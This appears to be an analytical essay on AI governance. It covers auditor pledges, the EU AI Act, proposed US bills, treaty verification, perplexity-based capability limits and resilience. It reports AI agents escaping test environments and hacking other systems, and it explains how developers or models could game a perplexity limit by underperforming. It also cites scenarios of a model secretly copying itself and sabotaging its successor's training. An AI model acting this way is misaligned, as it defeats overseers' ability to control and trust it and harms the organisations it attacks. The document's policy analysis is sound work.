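For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, evaluators assessed whole companies, including their best internal models, and planned to repeat the assessment at intervals instead of waiting for product launches. This design would help detect a slow decline in standards, which requires repeating the same assessment.

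In September, companies signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) and pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to hire auditors and set up internal safety teams. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what standards those auditors should expect.

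The Accord is also voluntary, and its pledge is loose. OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling the pledge, which Mowshowitz thinks is plausible. If so, a company could fulfill it with assessments that end after a few weeks. The main benefit may be that six companies now have to find auditors at the same time, which should draw more people into auditing. However, demand could grow faster than expertise, and auditors new to the subject could accept whatever the companies show them.

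### Laws that companies cannot cancel

Companies cannot withdraw from a law as they can from a pledge, and the European Union already has a law on AI. Since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a fixed sum, a fine based on turnover keeps pace with a company's growth.

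The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), also from The Next Web, notes that some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model on sale but not the experiments in which the most serious known incidents occurred.

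The United States has no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What distinguishes it | Where it may weaken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
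| EU AI Act | In force | Fines and limits on sale | May not reach research before release |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed | Lets the government block models without detailed federal rules | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval comes after internal use has begun |
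| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for developers, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The MONITOR Act has the clearest rule, because a model without approval stays off the market. But a company that uses a model internally first already gets much of its benefit and some of its danger. The SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators where models are developed, but its 18-month delay is a drawback. At the ten-week interval between Sol and Astra, seven or eight model generations would pass in that time, and the evaluators would be inspecting systems that nobody had seen when Congress wrote the law.

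Its liability rule could stay effective longer than its inspections. Developers would be liable for unintended acts that their models commit against third parties. An injured company can sue even if the regulator's staff have stopped paying attention, so the rule depends less on any one group's vigilance. It works poorly for very large disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and victims can sue only if they know what harmed them.

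Any of these laws would need people to carry it out. METR has six evaluators at Anthropic, and putting six at each of the Accord's six companies would take 36 experts, whom the companies also want to hire. Weinberg treated pay as a sign of whether an industry took its keepers seriously, and the same test applies here. A regulator that pays far less than the companies will lose its best people to them within one generation of staff, and will then depend on the companies to explain their own models, as the FAA depended on Boeing.

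The choice of the Commerce Department is another concern because it also promotes American industry. Its record on export controls includes the untested industry forecast of 2002 and the reported pause in the Megaspeed investigation. None of the three proposals makes the AI regulator independent of the department, whereas the investigators of American aviation accidents are independent of the Transportation Department.

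Leaving state laws in force is a partial safeguard, because companies would have to influence several governments instead of one, and if one regulator grows lax over twenty years, another may still be doing its job. A real drawback is that developers face several sets of rules.

Rules on conflicts of interest are a cheaper protection. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Congress could require a similar wait before government evaluators take jobs with companies they have inspected, though this would make the evaluator posts harder to fill.

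### A treaty and an inspectorate for AI

National laws do not bind foreign rivals, and a company or country that fears falling behind has a reason to loosen its rules. An international agreement could reduce that pressure. Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA to monitor national rules for frontier AI, and a counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty based on controlling AI chips.

Inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was training a forbidden model or running an undeclared data centre. Wasil, Reed and colleagues sort the available methods into three groups. The first group, which includes satellite images and tips from whistleblowers, needs no cooperation from the suspected country. The second, which includes visits to data centres, needs its consent. The third relies on chip features that could record or report how owners use the chips. The first group is the hardest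 for a government to block, but it reveals little about what a data centre is computing.

Large data centres, like uranium enrichment plants, are expensive and hard to hide, which would help inspectors. But the removal of a model would be harder to detect than the removal of uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, whereas a model's weights can be copied onto a disk and taken away while the original stays in place. Timing inspections would also be harder. Monthly checks may be enough for highly enriched uranium, but AI inspectors would have to visit at intervals shorter than a forbidden training run, or else monitor continuously.

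Demand is a more basic problem. The nuclear treaty lasted partly because most governments decided they were better off without the bomb. Hardly any government thinks it would be better off without frontier AI, which could bring medicines and economic growth as well as weapons. A treaty that allowed only a few countries to build it would have to offer the rest much more than the help with peaceful nuclear technology that non-nuclear states receive.

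The wider history of arms control does not suggest that inspection is easy to achieve. For *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, listed in a database at Uppsala University, into four levels. They did this work during a two-day research event in April 2026.

| Level of oversight | What it means |
| --- | --- |
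| Verified compliance | An independent body has the right to check |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves and nobody checks |
| Consultation | States can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows |
| None | The agreement provides no oversight |

The last group was the largest, with about 50 agreements, or nearly 40 per cent. Wan and colleagues state in a heading that 40 per cent of all regulated weapons have no oversight, but they counted agreements rather than weapons, so a pact between two countries about a few gunboats counts as much as a nuclear treaty with 190 members. They also do not explain how they classified borderline cases, so other researchers might get a somewhat different share.

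The figure measures only how often governments left oversight out. Showing that agreements without it fail sooner would require comparing how long agreements at each level of oversight lasted. Individual cases are mixed. The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, which limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes, has no inspectorate and is still in force. The treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles had thorough inspections and ended in 2019.

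Wan and colleagues also found that countries made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. They conclude that such inspection has been dying out for thirty years. Counting only new agreements exaggerates the decline, because more states can join old ones. Most of the states that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol of 1997, for example, did so after 1999. The outlook is still poor. According to Wan and colleagues, states accept inspection when they have a lot to lose from hidden cheating and no other way to detect it. The United States and China do not yet see frontier AI that way, though they may come to.

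For military AI, Wan and colleagues recommend copying the campaign against cluster munitions. States frustrated by vetoes in a United Nations forum agreed on a goal, set a two-year deadline, allowed majority votes and included civil society groups. The resulting convention has 111 members. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since. This approach suits a weapon that many countries own, because each country that gives it up reduces the harm. It is much less suited to frontier models because nearly all the leading developers are in two countries, and an agreement without those countries would restrain almost none of them.

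Britain plans to try a forum that includes both. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 works by consensus, so a single member can weaken the text, as happened with the nuclear treaty's failed reviews. On the Uppsala scale, a promise to disclose risks would reach the second level. The compact would reach the first only if the independent checkers had a right of access that no government or company could refuse.

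A modest agreement could still do some good if it made countries report incidents in the same form, as airline pilots do with near misses. Governments would then have evidence on which to base a stricter agreement after a serious accident. But the great powers might not enforce it against their friends, as has happened with the nuclear treaty.

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model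 predicts text. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)).

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely choices. If the probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is appealing because anyone with the model and a secret sample of text can calculate it without writing hundreds of test questions, and it can reveal progress before a company releases anything. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that the logarithm of perplexity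 had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.8, so its perplexity is 1.25. Its developer could add a step that makes the probabilities less extreme, lowering 0.8 to 0.5 and raising the perplexity to 2. The model would still rank the same token first and could give the same answers. An inspector could reverse this by adjusting the probabilities, but a developer might instead train the model to do badly on the kind of text in the sample.

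Kaplan's other objection is more serious for safety. Perplexity mainly measures what a model learns from text before reinforcement learning begins. A limit on perplexity would push laboratories to get more of their progress from reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August. Laboratories could therefore stay within the limit while their models became more capable in a more worrying way. A combination of measures, some of them secret, would be harder to evade, though the companies would also have more to dispute.

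An effective limit would give overseers more time to study each model before the next one arrives, but it would not stop other developers from catching up. If the leading companies stopped at some level, open-weight models four to seven months behind would reach it in about that time unless their developers joined the agreement. Everyone would then have the same capabilities, although these would be less dangerous than those the leaders could have built.

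The limits are also meant to rise, as the American limits on computer exports did, partly based on what the industry says. Companies that set their own limits, judge their own safeguards and lose money while they wait would have even more reason to raise the limits too soon. The SAFE AI Act would at least give a regulator the final decision by letting it require limits, but the regulator would need to be able to tell when a company's evidence was weak.

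### Making failure less harmful

Inspections, laws, treaties and limits all need competent people to keep doing their jobs for decades. Another response to erosion from outside is to use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads widely, to make that capability less dangerous once many people have it. One way to do this is to control the other inputs an attacker needs, as Sytsma recommends.

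The defences needed depend on the harm. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs genetic material and laboratory supplies as well as advice from a model, so screening DNA orders can stop a person whom no AI company would have noticed. Hacking requires little more than a computer and an internet connection, so defenders have to protect the targets instead, by repairing old software, separating critical systems from the internet and practising how to restore them. Hospitals, power companies and water systems can do much of this however frontier AI develops. It also protects them from ordinary criminals and accidents, which should make the spending easier to defend in years when no AI attack occurs.

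Resilience shifts some of the responsibility for preventing harm from AI companies to others, such as DNA companies that have to screen orders honestly and technicians who have to install updates. They can grow careless too, but their failures are separate from those of the AI companies, so an attacker has to get past both. Defences also have to improve as attacks become more common. If screening catches 95 per cent of dangerous orders, five out of 100 attempts will succeed. If cheaper AI leads to 1,000 attempts, 50 will succeed unless screening improves. Defences that work well can also lose support because nobody sees the attacks they prevented.

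A more fundamental objection is that these measures are designed to address misuse by people. They depend on trusted people getting a capability first and having some months to prepare before others acquire it. A model that escapes its developer's control already has the capability, so defenders get no head start. Apollo Research warns that some of the most severe risks of this kind may arise inside a company, long before it releases the model.

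The objection is strong, but resilience still limits what an escaped model can do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had to find weaknesses in other organisations' systems, and better-protected systems would have been harder to enter. A DNA company that checks its customers can refuse an order whether a person or a program placed it.

Hospitals and DNA suppliers would not see sabotage within an AI company. Apollo's examples of such sabotage are a model that secretly starts running copies of itself on the developer's computers and one that corrupts the training of its successor. The corrupted successor might go on sale before anyone outside the company knew there was a problem. The first sign might be one engineer's remark to another about an odd result, in internal messages that OpenAI's assessors cannot yet read.
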